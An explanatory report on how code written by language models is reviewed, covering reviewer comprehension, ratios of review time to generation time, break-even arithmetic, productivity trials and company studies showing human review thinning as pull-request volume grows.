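# Reviewing code written by language models: how long it takes, how much testing it needs, and what skipping it risks

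## What code review is for, and what changes when a model writes the code

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it is added to the team's shared code. The practice descends from the formal inspections that Michael Fagan described at IBM in 1976, in which a group went through a program line by line in long meetings. Most teams have since settled on a lighter form, in which a colleague reads the change in a review tool when they have time and either approves it or asks for corrections.

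Code review developed around human authors, but at some companies people now write only a small part of the code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of proposed changes that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90%. The company had set out to double its output with AI, so its share is probably higher than at most companies. Anthropic, which sells AI models that write code, reports in a securities filing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026.

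A model can produce a change in minutes. The work needed to confirm that the change is correct and safe depends partly on what purposes review served when people wrote the code.

### One change, from request to release

Suppose an online shop wants to give business customers a discount on invoices above a certain amount. Someone writes down the request, and a developer either edits the code or hands the request to a coding agent. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and can submit its work with little step-by-step direction. Generation time is how long the model takes to produce the change.

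A change should come with tests, which are small programs that run the new code on known inputs and compare the result with the right answer, such as the total on a 1,000-euro order from a business customer. A server typically runs the tests, old and new, whenever someone submits a change, which developers call continuous integration. Many teams also have it run static analysis, which checks the code for known faulty patterns without running it. Some of those patterns are vulnerabilities, flaws that let someone do what the system should forbid, such as opening another customer's invoice by changing a number in the web address. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the standard numbered list of types of software weakness. If nobody wrote down whether the discount applies before or after tax, neither the tests nor the analysis can show which is correct.

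The developer or the agent now submits the work as a pull request (PR), a proposed set of code changes that others check before it enters the shared code. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes this process at Meta. The PR author writes a summary and a test plan, which lists the steps they took to validate the change so that a reviewer can repeat them. The review tool highlights added and removed lines and shows the test results. The PR author picks one or more reviewers, who ask questions and suggest corrections, sometimes over several rounds. The change can proceed once one reviewer accepts it.

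A substantive review is a human review with at least one written comment. A silent approval is an approval with no comment, and the record alone doesn't show how much of the code the approver read. Some teams also use an AI reviewer, a model that comments on, approves or rejects PRs. After approval, the change is merged into the shared code, and the new version is then deployed to the machines that customers use.

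### What reviewers hope to find, and what they find

In the classic study of why people review code, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed and interviewed 17 developers and testers at Microsoft, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the top reason for 44% of the programmers, and keeping the code maintainable (readable, consistent and free of dead parts) was the top reason for 39%. Fewer people put spreading knowledge first, though all but one of the interviewees mentioned it unprompted. Responsibility also came up, with managers wanting to ensure that nobody could change the product "secretly" and that a second person knew each part of it.

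The comments themselves did not match the survey. Only 14% concerned defects, against 29% on code improvements, and most of the defects were small logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Five of the 570 comments were about security. Two years later, *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), also from Microsoft, reported that about 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect and at least half dealt with maintainability.

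That title claims more than the 15% figure supports. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out that the share of comments that concern defects differs from the detection rate, which is the share of the flaws in a change that review and testing find before release. At four comments per review, a 15% share would still put a defect comment in about half of all reviews. Neither Microsoft study had a count of the flaws in the changes, so neither could show what fraction reviewers missed. The two studies do support the claim that most review comments concern things other than defects, and Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees said the defects reviewers catch tend to be the obvious ones.

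According to Bacchelli and Bird, reviewers often do not understand a change well enough to catch more defects. Their respondents said finding defects requires more understanding than any other purpose of review, and 91% said unfamiliar files take longer to review. Figures from Czerwonka and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Code authors judged a third of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about two thirds by the reviewer's third review of it.

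Some programmers think code review shouldn't be for finding bugs at all. Glyph, a programmer and blogger, argues in *What Is Code Review For?* that tired humans are bad at finding bugs and that tests and scanners should do it instead. Glyph sees review as a way to teach newcomers how a team works and to notice recurring mistakes. Because a model mostly doesn't learn from a reviewer's comments as a colleague would, Glyph concludes that each recurring error in machine-written code needs a new automated check.

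### What an author learns by writing

All of this assumed that at least the author understood the change. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) explains that this understanding came from the slow, difficult work of writing the code. Even someone who writes code badly has to work out what it should do and how the parts fit, and so forms a partial mental model of the system, which the computer scientist Peter Naur called its "theory". Someone who prompts a language model can accept working code without forming that mental model. Storey describes a student team that shipped quickly with AI but got stuck in week eight of a course. Simple changes broke things in unexpected places, and nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions.

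*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measures the loss. Its 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one small Java method without a model and another with a chat model's help, and read the description of a third task without solving it. The experimenters then planted four faults in each of the participant's two solutions and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them by reading alone.

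| Code under inspection | Planted faults found | Average search time |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with the model | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People who had prompted a model for the code were thus more like authors than strangers. The programming task took them about 14 and a half minutes on average, compared with about 25 minutes without the model. They then spent half a minute longer searching for faults and found fewer of them.

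The experiment's set-up helped the model's users achieve this good result. Each task was a single method. The model, a version of Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode switched off, failed one of the tasks on the first attempt in all ten of the experimenters' trials, so people had to work on what it gave them, and five participants said that their earlier mistakes had shown them where to look. A current coding agent removes much of that work. Even in this experiment, participants who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. Oertel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website, and those who used a coding agent scored substantially lower than chatbot users on questions about their own code. Another small study they cite, with 21 people, found no major difference between working with AI and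 without. Using a model does seem to reduce understanding, but the size of the loss depends a good deal on how much of the work the person still does.

An ordinary reviewer is in the same position as the participants who had not seen the code before. Those participants missed a third of the faults in one short method, even though they knew it had faults, and about one in eight of the places they marked had no fault.

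Code review normally leaves two people knowing something about a change, its author and its reviewer, but when an agent writes the change, the reviewer may be the only one. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Osmani notes that agents do reason about alternatives as they work, but the tools usually discard that reasoning once the change exists, so the reviewer has to reconstruct it. Osmani's remedy is to attach to the PR a log of what the agent was trying to do and what it ruled out. Without some such record, people who don't understand the code may have the AI change it again, which can leave them understanding even less. A developer in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described handing bugs back to the AI because people could not understand the code, then rerunning the tests.

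Whether people need this knowledge at all is disputed. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can write explanations and summaries on demand, and that these spread knowledge more reliably than a busy colleague's remarks. Storey worries that generated documentation makes a team seem to understand more than it does, so the gap is harder to notice. An explanation helps only if somebody absorbs it, and one way to check is to ask them about the change. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners' discussions, recommends using review as a "comprehension gate", in which reviewers probe the reasoning behind a change as well as its behaviour.

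### Why machine-written code is hard to judge

*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) also uses the image of a gate. A programmer who works without AI on unfamiliar code has to understand it or the change will fail, so the work checks the programmer's understanding. When a model wrote the change and it has already passed its tests, the reviewer has only their own judgment of whether they understand it, and Spinellis gives four reasons to distrust that judgment.

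One is the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little competence overrate themselves because they lack the skills to judge their own performance, which are the same skills they need to perform well. Junior programmers are most at risk. Experienced people are still prone to the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that they understand how a mechanism works in far more detail than they do. The original experiments used devices such as sewing machines and can openers, and Spinellis suspects that algorithms and software designs produce the same illusion.

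A model builds its output from likely continuations, so its faulty code tends to look correct, which adds to the difficulty of review. A human error, by contrast, often starts from a slip or a misconception that a second person, thinking differently, may notice. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the habit of trusting automated systems too much and checking them too little. It leads people to accept wrong suggestions, such as a duplicated routine, and to overlook omissions, such as a missing test.

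These are inferences from general psychology, and Spinellis offers no measurements of code reviewers. The experiment by Oertel and colleagues only partly supports the first two. Participants who rated their understanding one point higher on a five-point scale needed about 20% less time per fault, so they had some idea of how well they understood the code. But 18 of 33 gave the same rating to their own code and the model's, although the group did worse on the model's. Participants had also just worked on both pieces of code, unlike a reviewer seeing the code for the first time.

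Code can be hard to judge even when it isn't bad. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that many of the company's staff considered Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all staff agreed.

Agents make the problem worse because they now write code faster than anyone can read it. Osmani points out that review used to keep pace by accident, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Kent Beck, a veteran programmer, remembers that period less fondly in *Party of One for Code Review!*, a post sponsored by a seller of AI review tools. He recalls that PRs sat for days and that busy reviewers, himself included, approved things they had not really understood. One rule of thumb puts careful review at 5 to 15 times the generation time, and the number of PRs is growing too.

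### Effort and latency

Comparisons of review time easily go wrong because people use the term for two different things. Review effort is the working time people spend reading, testing and correcting a change. Review latency is the elapsed time the change spends in review, including waiting.

Suppose the agent spends four minutes generating the code for the shop's invoice discount and submits it at four in the afternoon. A reviewer opens it at ten the next morning, works on it for 20 minutes and approves it. The effort is 20 minutes and the latency is 18 hours and 20 minutes. The review ratio is effort divided by generation time, which is 5 here, while using latency instead of effort would give 275.

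Czerwonka and colleagues report that developers spent an average of six hours a week reviewing other people's changes, and that the median change waited about 24 hours for all its approvals. The wait can change without a change in the time spent reviewing. In an experiment at Meta with 12,500 authors, Rigby and colleagues took PRs whose authors had asked a whole team for review and assigned each one to a named person, chosen at random from the top three candidates. Time in review fell by 11.6%, and they found no sign that reviewers rushed. The changes had most likely been waiting for someone to feel responsible for them.

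Even latency has several definitions. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) lists a handful, including GitHub's "time to merge", which starts at the first commit (the first saved version of the change) and so can include time spent writing. The "review lead" used by He and colleagues starts at the first human review and leaves out the wait before it. Some published figures mix latency with the time developers spend reviewing. *Learning to Boost the Efficiency of Modern Code Review* (2021) puts review at 13% to 25% of developers' time at a German company, but the estimate rests partly on how long tasks sat in the "code review" state, which is latency.

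Effort is harder to record. Meta logs how long a reviewer looks at a change on screen, which approximates effort but leaves out time spent running the code or questioning its author. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers talked to the author in person 20% to 40% of the time.

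## How long review takes compared with generating the code

The rule of thumb that careful review takes 5 to 15 times as long as generating the code comes from a March 2026 comment on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Users were arguing about a reported rule that senior engineers at Amazon must approve junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies having such a rule, according to Fortune (2026). A user called marginalia_nu wrote that reviewing a model's work and making it fix its errors and inefficiencies should take "something like 5-15X" as long as the model takes to implement the feature. The user added that if an expert does this, the result is usually correct and of high quality.

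This is one practitioner's experience, not a measurement. The comment includes no log of hours, number of changes, model name or count of the errors that remained afterwards. The reviewer is also the person directing the model, and marginalia_nu advises watching the model while it works because reviewing after the fact is "a bit sketchy". So the 5 to 15 covers the author's work before submitting a PR, including corrections, but not a colleague's review of the finished PR.

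Others in the thread took that colleague's side, also without data. devonbleak complained of changes that take 10 minutes to generate and submit but at least 30 to understand and criticise, a review ratio of at least 3. kavalg called that a gross underestimate and put the ratio nearer 10, especially if it includes what a senior engineer loses by switching between tasks.

### Whether careful review leaves any time saved

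locusofself asked whether the model saves any time if review takes that long. happytoexplain said it doesn't, because writing code was never the slow part of the job. He or she added that exceptions, such as a one-off script that downloads and sorts some logs, need little review but are too rare to matter. marginalia_nu was more hopeful, saying that straightforward changes probably take about as long with the model as without it, but that it helps with tedious chores and, more surprisingly, with some of the trickier jobs, where an expert can refine its first attempt.

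strogonoff argued that a proper review always takes longer than writing the code. The reviewer has to understand the problem and work out a solution, just as an author would, and then also has to understand the other solution and compare the two. If that is right, no model can save time on a change that gets a proper review.

strogonoff's description doesn't match Osmani's recollection that seniors could read human code faster than juniors wrote it, or the recollection in *The Final Bottleneck*, a February 2026 blog post. Both views can be right if reviewers of human code seldom solved the problem themselves and relied on the author to have done so. But someone who prompts an agent may not have solved the problem either. Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that working with AI takes a better understanding of the system than working without it, which would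 make reviewing machine-written code more like what strogonoff describes.

rectang disagreed that machine-written code needs close review in the first place. Their method is to work in small increments, tell the model to make the smallest possible change, think through how each step could fail, build in checks for those failures, and write tests that exercise every path. After that, they said, a light review is enough. marginalia_nu replied that with increments that small you might as well write the code yourself. rectang said they were significantly faster this way, above all in unfamiliar territory, and marginalia_nu answered that unfamiliar territory is where people fail to notice a model's mistakes.

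How far tests can replace reading the code depends on the system, and the discussion didn't settle it. But rectang's method clearly moves some of the effort earlier, because somebody still has to think of the possible failures and check that the tests cover them. rectang conceded that people who can do this tend to be experienced, so the method may not be economical. ritlo expected the same shift across the industry. Much commercial code has few automated tests and only a sketchy specification, so the time that models save may go into writing tests and specifications, and the result could be better-tested software produced at about the old speed.

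### The break-even ratio

Some arithmetic shows when a given review ratio still saves time. Call the generation time g and the review ratio R. Review effort is then g × R, and the whole job takes

g + gR = g(1 + R).

If writing the change by hand would take a time w, the model saves time as long as g(1 + R) is less than w. Solving for R gives the break-even ratio:

R = w/g − 1.

If an agent generates a change in 10 minutes and review takes 5 to 15 times as long, the two steps together take 60 to 160 minutes.

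| Time to write by hand | Break-even ratio | Result at a ratio of 5 | Result at a ratio of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 | Breaks even | Loses 100 minutes |
| 2 hours | 11 | Saves 60 minutes | Loses 40 minutes |
| 4 hours | 23 | Saves 180 minutes | Saves 80 minutes |

So the model saves time on a four-hour task anywhere in marginalia_nu's range, but at best breaks even on a one-hour task. Both sides in the thread could be describing their own work accurately, because people whose tasks mostly take an hour by hand would see no benefit from a model that saves others half a day.

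The formula leaves out a colleague's review in both cases, which doesn't affect the result if the review takes equally long for either version. If the machine-written version takes 20 minutes more of the colleague's time, the author has only 40 minutes to work with on the one-hour task, and the break-even ratio falls from 5 to 3. SchemaLoad, describing this from the reviewer's side, said that the person whose name is on the task saves time and the reviewer who has to verify the work loses it. A team that counts only its authors' hours would record this as a gain.

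The formula also assumes that the developer waits while the model works. A developer who does something else during the run spends only gR on the change, and the break-even ratio rises to w/g. This matters little for a 10-minute run (6 instead of 5 on the one-hour task) but a good deal for an agent that runs unattended for two hours. Switching to other work and back also takes time, however.

### Why a faster model makes the ratio look worse

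*Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (Pennarun, 2026) gives an example in which using a model saves no time. Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale, imagines a bug fix that takes 30 minutes by hand. Claude writes it in 3 minutes, and the developer then spends 27 minutes reviewing the code in a back-and-forth with the model. The review ratio is 9, which is in the middle of marginalia_nu's range and is also the break-even ratio for this task (30/3 − 1).

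If a new model writes the same fix in one minute, the review still takes 27 minutes because the code is the same. The ratio of review time to generation time rises from 9 to 27, even though the whole job is two minutes shorter. Even a model that generated the fix instantly would save only 3 of the original 30 minutes, so only a shorter review can make this job much faster.

The ratio can also mislead in the other direction, by exaggerating an improvement. Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes and its change needs 60 minutes of review, a ratio of 6. A newer agent works for 30 minutes because it spends an extra 20 testing and repairing its own code, and the review drops to 45 minutes. The ratio falls by a factor of four, to 1.5, but the reviewer saves only 15 minutes and the whole job takes five minutes longer.

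Teams should track minutes of review per change as well as the ratio of review time to generation time. Minutes measure the time people spend, and they stay comparable when the model changes. Grouping them by size and kind of change helps, since an average that mixes spelling corrections with database migrations isn't accurate for either. The ratio is still useful for the narrower question of whether to give a particular task to a model.

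Neither number measures how good the review was. A reviewer can bring the ratio close to zero by approving everything unread. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from practitioners' posts, proposes that scepticism about AI code makes people review more deeply, which makes reviews more effective but slower. If so, the ratio depends partly on how deeply the reviewer chooses to review. A lower ratio is an improvement only if reviewers still find at least the same share of defects.

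The tenfold slowdown in Pennarun's title differs from marginalia_nu's rule because it measures elapsed time, including waiting. Pennarun's rule of thumb is that each layer of approval makes a process take ten times as long, so the 30-minute fix takes about five hours to get past a colleague, and nearly all of that is waiting. If the developer skips the 27 minutes and submits unread code, Pennarun says the colleague will still take five hours and will also be annoyed.

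### How fast the rule expects people to read

Reading time depends on how much code there is, not on how quickly a model wrote it, so the length of a change gives a rough check on the range of 5 to 15. Suppose an agent produces a 1,000-line change in 10 minutes. The reviewer would have 50 minutes at a ratio of 5 and 150 minutes at a ratio of 15, or three to nine seconds a line. That time also has to cover running the code and getting the model to correct it.

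A reviewer can read a line of code in three seconds, but perhaps not also consider what happens when its input is empty. At that pace, a 30-line method takes a minute and a half. Participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues spent an average of at least four minutes on one short, unfamiliar method and still missed faults. A reviewer of 1,000 lines also has to keep track of how the parts affect one another.

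A reviewer who took 18 seconds a line, or 200 lines an hour, would need five hours for the same change, 30 times as long as generating it took. At that pace, marginalia_nu's rule holds only if ten minutes of generation produces about 170 to 500 lines. The 200 lines an hour is an assumption, and actual speed depends on the code. Repetitive configuration is quick to review, while twenty lines that control who may open an invoice can need an hour. The calculation suggests that the rule suits modest changes but underestimates review time when a fast agent writes a lot of code. One practitioner in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* called reviewing 5,000 lines of AI-generated code after the fact "miserable". At three to nine seconds a line, that review would take about 4 to 12.5 hours.

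### What METR measured

The most detailed measurements of effort come from developer trials run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. The tasks took two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for each one.

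Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The tools were those of early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the figure is too old to guide decisions about current agents. The trial is still useful for its record of how people spent their time. The researchers labelled what developers were doing in screen recordings, at a resolution of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the model's output and 4% waiting for it. On a two-hour task, that is roughly 11 minutes of review and 5 of waiting, so review took a little over twice as long as waiting.

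That is well below 5, but the two figures count different things. The definition of review effort includes testing, while testing and debugging had a separate category in the recordings. Waiting time also understates generation time whenever the developer did something else while the model worked. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of what the models generated, and rejecting a bad suggestion can take seconds, so a low ratio may partly reflect rejected output. But most participants reported making major changes to the code they accepted.

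In the trial by Becker and colleagues, PR authors spent an average of 15 minutes on a task after its review if AI was allowed and 9 minutes if it wasn't, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a trial of this size. The trial did not time the colleagues who reviewed the finished PRs.

The break-even formula helps to explain the slowdown. These developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and had made about 1,500 contributions each, so they could write a change quickly by hand, which makes w small and the break-even ratio low. The slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. The projects were also large, at 1.1 million lines on average, and had demanding standards, which made it harder for the models to produce acceptable code. Becker and colleagues expected that developers working on small new projects, or in code they didn't know, might well see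 a substantial gain.

METR (2026) tried to update the result with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with AI having no effect on the time taken.

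METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. By then many developers disliked working without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Such tasks have a very high break-even ratio, so the trial was missing the cases in which a model helps most. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put people off too. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

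### How far to trust people's own figures

Before starting, the developers in the 2025 trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, when AI had actually made them slower. In the Hacker News thread, johnnyanmac cited this result against rectang's claim to be significantly faster, and rectang admitted sometimes spending longer rewording a prompt than it would have taken to write the code. The same doubt applies to marginalia_nu's rule, because a remembered ratio of 5 to 15 could be wrong in either direction.

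Records made task by task were much more accurate. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% according to the times developers reported and 25% according to the length of the recordings. The time a developer expected a task to take without AI also correlated with the time it then took, at 0.59 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). These forecasts matter for the break-even formula because w is the one quantity that nobody observes once an agent has done the job. An estimate of w written down before the agent starts is usable, at least for telling long tasks from short ones, but a later estimate can be distorted by the impression the agent has left.

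Tracking time is harder when developers run several agents at once. In the second trial, METR found these developers' reported times unreliable because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy.

### What the 2026 studies add

None of the 2026 studies discussed here times reviewers at scale and compares their review time with how long the same changes took to generate. No other study that does so has turned up. There is only indirect evidence about whether machine-written changes take more work to review.

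*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found that AI-generated changes received 1.39 times as many review comments as human-written ones, and 1.92 times as many threads that the author had to resolve before merging. This probably means more work for reviewers and authors, but a comment can take ten seconds or an hour, so these ratios can't be converted into review time. Once merged, the AI-generated changes were less likely than the human-written ones to need reverting. The extra comments may have contributed to that, but this comparison can't show that they did.

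*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) divides the duration of a review by the thousands of lines changed. The duration is elapsed time, not the time reviewers spent working, so the result is not a reading rate, although it resembles one.

Many practitioners are sure that review now takes longer than writing did. One post collected in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* asserts that many engineers already spend more time reviewing AI-generated code than writing code by hand. Another describes being more drained by a few hours of reading such code than by twice as long spent writing. These are opinions, and people with complaints may post more often than people without. Still, the second post raises a problem with the break-even formula, which treats a minute of review as equal to a minute of writing. If review is more tiring, a task that only breaks even on time leaves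 the developer worse off.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 people to rank eight review activities from most to least time-consuming, once for human-written PRs that were candidates for merging and once for AI-written ones. For AI-written PRs, running the code locally or trying it out moved up by about one place, from an average rank of 5.98 to 4.91, while writing feedback moved down from 5.25 to 6.06. The ranks show a change in priorities but don't show whether total review time increased.

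If reviewers run machine-written code more than they run human code, estimating review effort from screen time, as Meta does, will undercount the effort spent on machine-written changes in particular. A team that wants its own ratio can have reviewers record how many minutes they spent on each change, including testing and corrections, and compare this with the agent's running time and the estimate of w that someone wrote down at the start.

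## Planning review capacity for a team

Once a team knows how many minutes a review takes, it can work out how many reviews its people have time for. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of PRs grew to 3.1 times its earlier level between early 2025 and April 2026, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times. At those rates, a team with 10 reviewers and 100 PRs a week would end up with 15 reviewers and 310 PRs, and each reviewer's weekly load would rise from 10 PRs to about 21.

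At 20 minutes a review, each person's weekly load rises from 3 hours 20 minutes to nearly 7 hours. That is heavy but possible, since the Microsoft developers in Czerwonka and colleagues' study averaged six hours of review a week. But the median PR at this company also grew from 35 to 61 lines. If review effort rises in proportion to length, a review takes about 35 minutes and each reviewer needs 12 hours a week.

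For a team to keep up, the review time it needs has to equal the review time it has:

V × c × m = N × h

Here V is the number of PRs a week, c the share that a person reviews, m the minutes per review, N the number of reviewers and h the minutes each reviewer spends reviewing each week. The team in the example started with 100 × 1 × 20 = 10 × 200.

If the 15 reviewers still spend 200 minutes a week each, they have 3,000 minutes for 310 PRs. They can review every PR less thoroughly, in just under 10 minutes each, or spend 20 minutes each on 48% of the PRs and skip the rest. They can also keep spending 20 minutes on every PR and let PRs wait. They would then finish 150 a week while 310 arrive, so after four weeks the backlog would be 640 PRs, more than four weeks' work. Letting PRs wait can work for a temporary surge, but if the volume stays high, reviewers will end up working more hours, reviewing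 less thoroughly or skipping some PRs, whether or not the team has chosen among these.

A plan that fills all of the reviewers' available time will produce slow reviews, because PRs arrive irregularly and waits get long before reviewers run out of time. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review lengths, the average wait is b/(1 − b) times the average review length, where b is the share of the reviewer's available time that is taken. The average wait is therefore four review lengths when the reviewer is 80% busy, and 19 when the reviewer is 95% busy.

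### What gave way at one company

The company in the study by He and colleagues sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, and none of the researchers worked there.

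PRs per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this rise came from AI, the researchers used a staggered difference-in-differences design. Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers measured how each person's output changed after starting and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at once, such as a holiday or the target itself. Their main estimate is that AI, at April 2026 levels of use, raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been. Other versions of the calculation gave smaller effects, some of which were not statistically significant.

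This comparison is about how much people wrote. The company-wide evidence on review is a before-and-after record, and the company also changed its review policy during that period. The share of PRs that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% of PRs to about 21%. Silent approvals stayed near half.

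Applied to the example's 100 and 310 PRs a week, those shares give these counts:

| Human review | PRs before | PRs after | Per reviewer before | Per reviewer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 39 | 65 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| None | 11 | 99 | – | – |

Each reviewer comments on about as many PRs as before. The additional PRs are mostly approved without comment or get no human review, and the number with no human review grows ninefold. In the company's own records, the median reviewer likewise commented on about three PRs a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The number of PRs a person reviews closely enough to comment on seems hard to raise, at least without giving them more time for review.

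A reviewer who silently approved a PR may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or an AI reviewer may already have raised the point. The fall in coverage was also partly deliberate, because late in the period the company began sending some PRs through AI review and automatic approval. None of this shows whether AI reviewers find the flaws that people would have found.

The increase in output was also uneven across the company. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The heaviest quarter of AI users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. A team that builds new services with a few enthusiastic AI users could therefore get far more PRs than it would expect from the company average. It would have some warning, because output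 rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI and then grew with use. This also makes the first month's figures a poor guide to how many reviewers a team will need.

### What flat revert rates can show

Although review was thinner, the share of PRs that undid an earlier change fell slightly. This is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because if the company had started merging many changes that visibly broke things, people would have had to undo them.

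He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their own work. Within a week of merging an AI-labelled PR, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other PRs. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a PR for a new feature, so they seem to have been busier generally.

A revert happens only when someone notices a problem and chooses to undo the change instead of patching it. If the invoice discount from the earlier example is wrong by a few cents, nobody may notice for months. A security hole can stay open until someone exploits it. People rarely revert code just because it is hard to maintain. The data end in April 2026, when many of the AI-written changes were only weeks or months old, so slower failures had little time to appear.

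The researchers estimate that a developer at April 2026 levels of AI use opened 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many PRs overall, so the number of reverts rose even though the revert rate fell. Bug fixes rose 2.6 times, faster than new features at 2.1 times. The researchers had no issue-tracker records, so they couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

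The flat revert rate therefore doesn't show that reviewers still caught as large a share of flaws as before. The rate could have stayed flat even if they missed more of the flaws that take a long time to surface.

### What happened at several hundred firms

A company with a public target and unlimited AI budgets isn't typical. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for confidential information but not for scientific content.

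Chen and Stratton also used a staggered comparison between firms that adopted AI coding agents early and firms that adopted them later or not at all. This comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have developed alike. They argue that a firm's adoption date depends largely on how long its legal approval, security checks and pilots take, and that this has little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

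In the version of 4 August 2026, agents raised the amount of code by 30%. The number of tasks marked as finished in the tracking tool Jira rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12% of the earlier average. Bigger tasks could have hidden a real gain, so the researchers used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. They found no change in the average predicted time.

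Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, gives the same version's review figures. Review time rose 49%, and the share of PRs that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, from 13% to 25%.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November 2026, using a different set of firms and five more months of data. The November figures below come from a summary by the software blogger Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

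| After adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms studied | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| PRs | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
| Comments per PR | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The August finding that firms didn't finish measurably more work may already be out of date. Better agents or the different sample could explain the change. In both versions, finished work grew much less than the amount of code. The review times measure latency, so reviewers did not necessarily spend 49% or 56% longer working on each PR.

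The November version also estimates that firms moved people from writing code to reviewing it, with coding labour down 22.7% and review labour up 43.4%. There is no sign of a similar shift at the company that He and colleagues studied, where the number of active authors grew about as fast as the number of reviewers. The typical Jellyfish firm also had only a third more PRs to review, which it could cover by reassigning people, but that is hardly possible when the number of PRs triples.

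This may explain why the two studies describe such different behaviour. Two days before his summary, Woodruff had written that most teams respond to large volumes of AI code by approving it unread. He withdrew the claim after reading the November paper, because reviews at these firms became longer and drew more comments, and bug reports per developer did not rise significantly. He still cautioned that firms that pay for such tracking software are probably more disciplined than most, and that counting bug reports does not measure outages.

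AI reviewers had also replaced less human work at these firms. According to Pipeline Mag, nearly 80% of the firms had used an AI review tool by March 2026, but the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests.

### Too many changes or worse drafts

Reviews can take longer because pull requests wait in a queue or because each one needs more work. More reviewers would shorten the queue, but if the code is poor, it takes less effort to improve it before review.

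Pipeline Mag attributes the increase in returned PRs to the drafts themselves. In the August data, the share of PRs that reviewers sent back almost doubled, although PR size did not change significantly. A long queue delays a PR but gives the reviewer no reason to reject it. The C++ study described earlier found more comments on AI-generated changes, which is consistent with this explanation.

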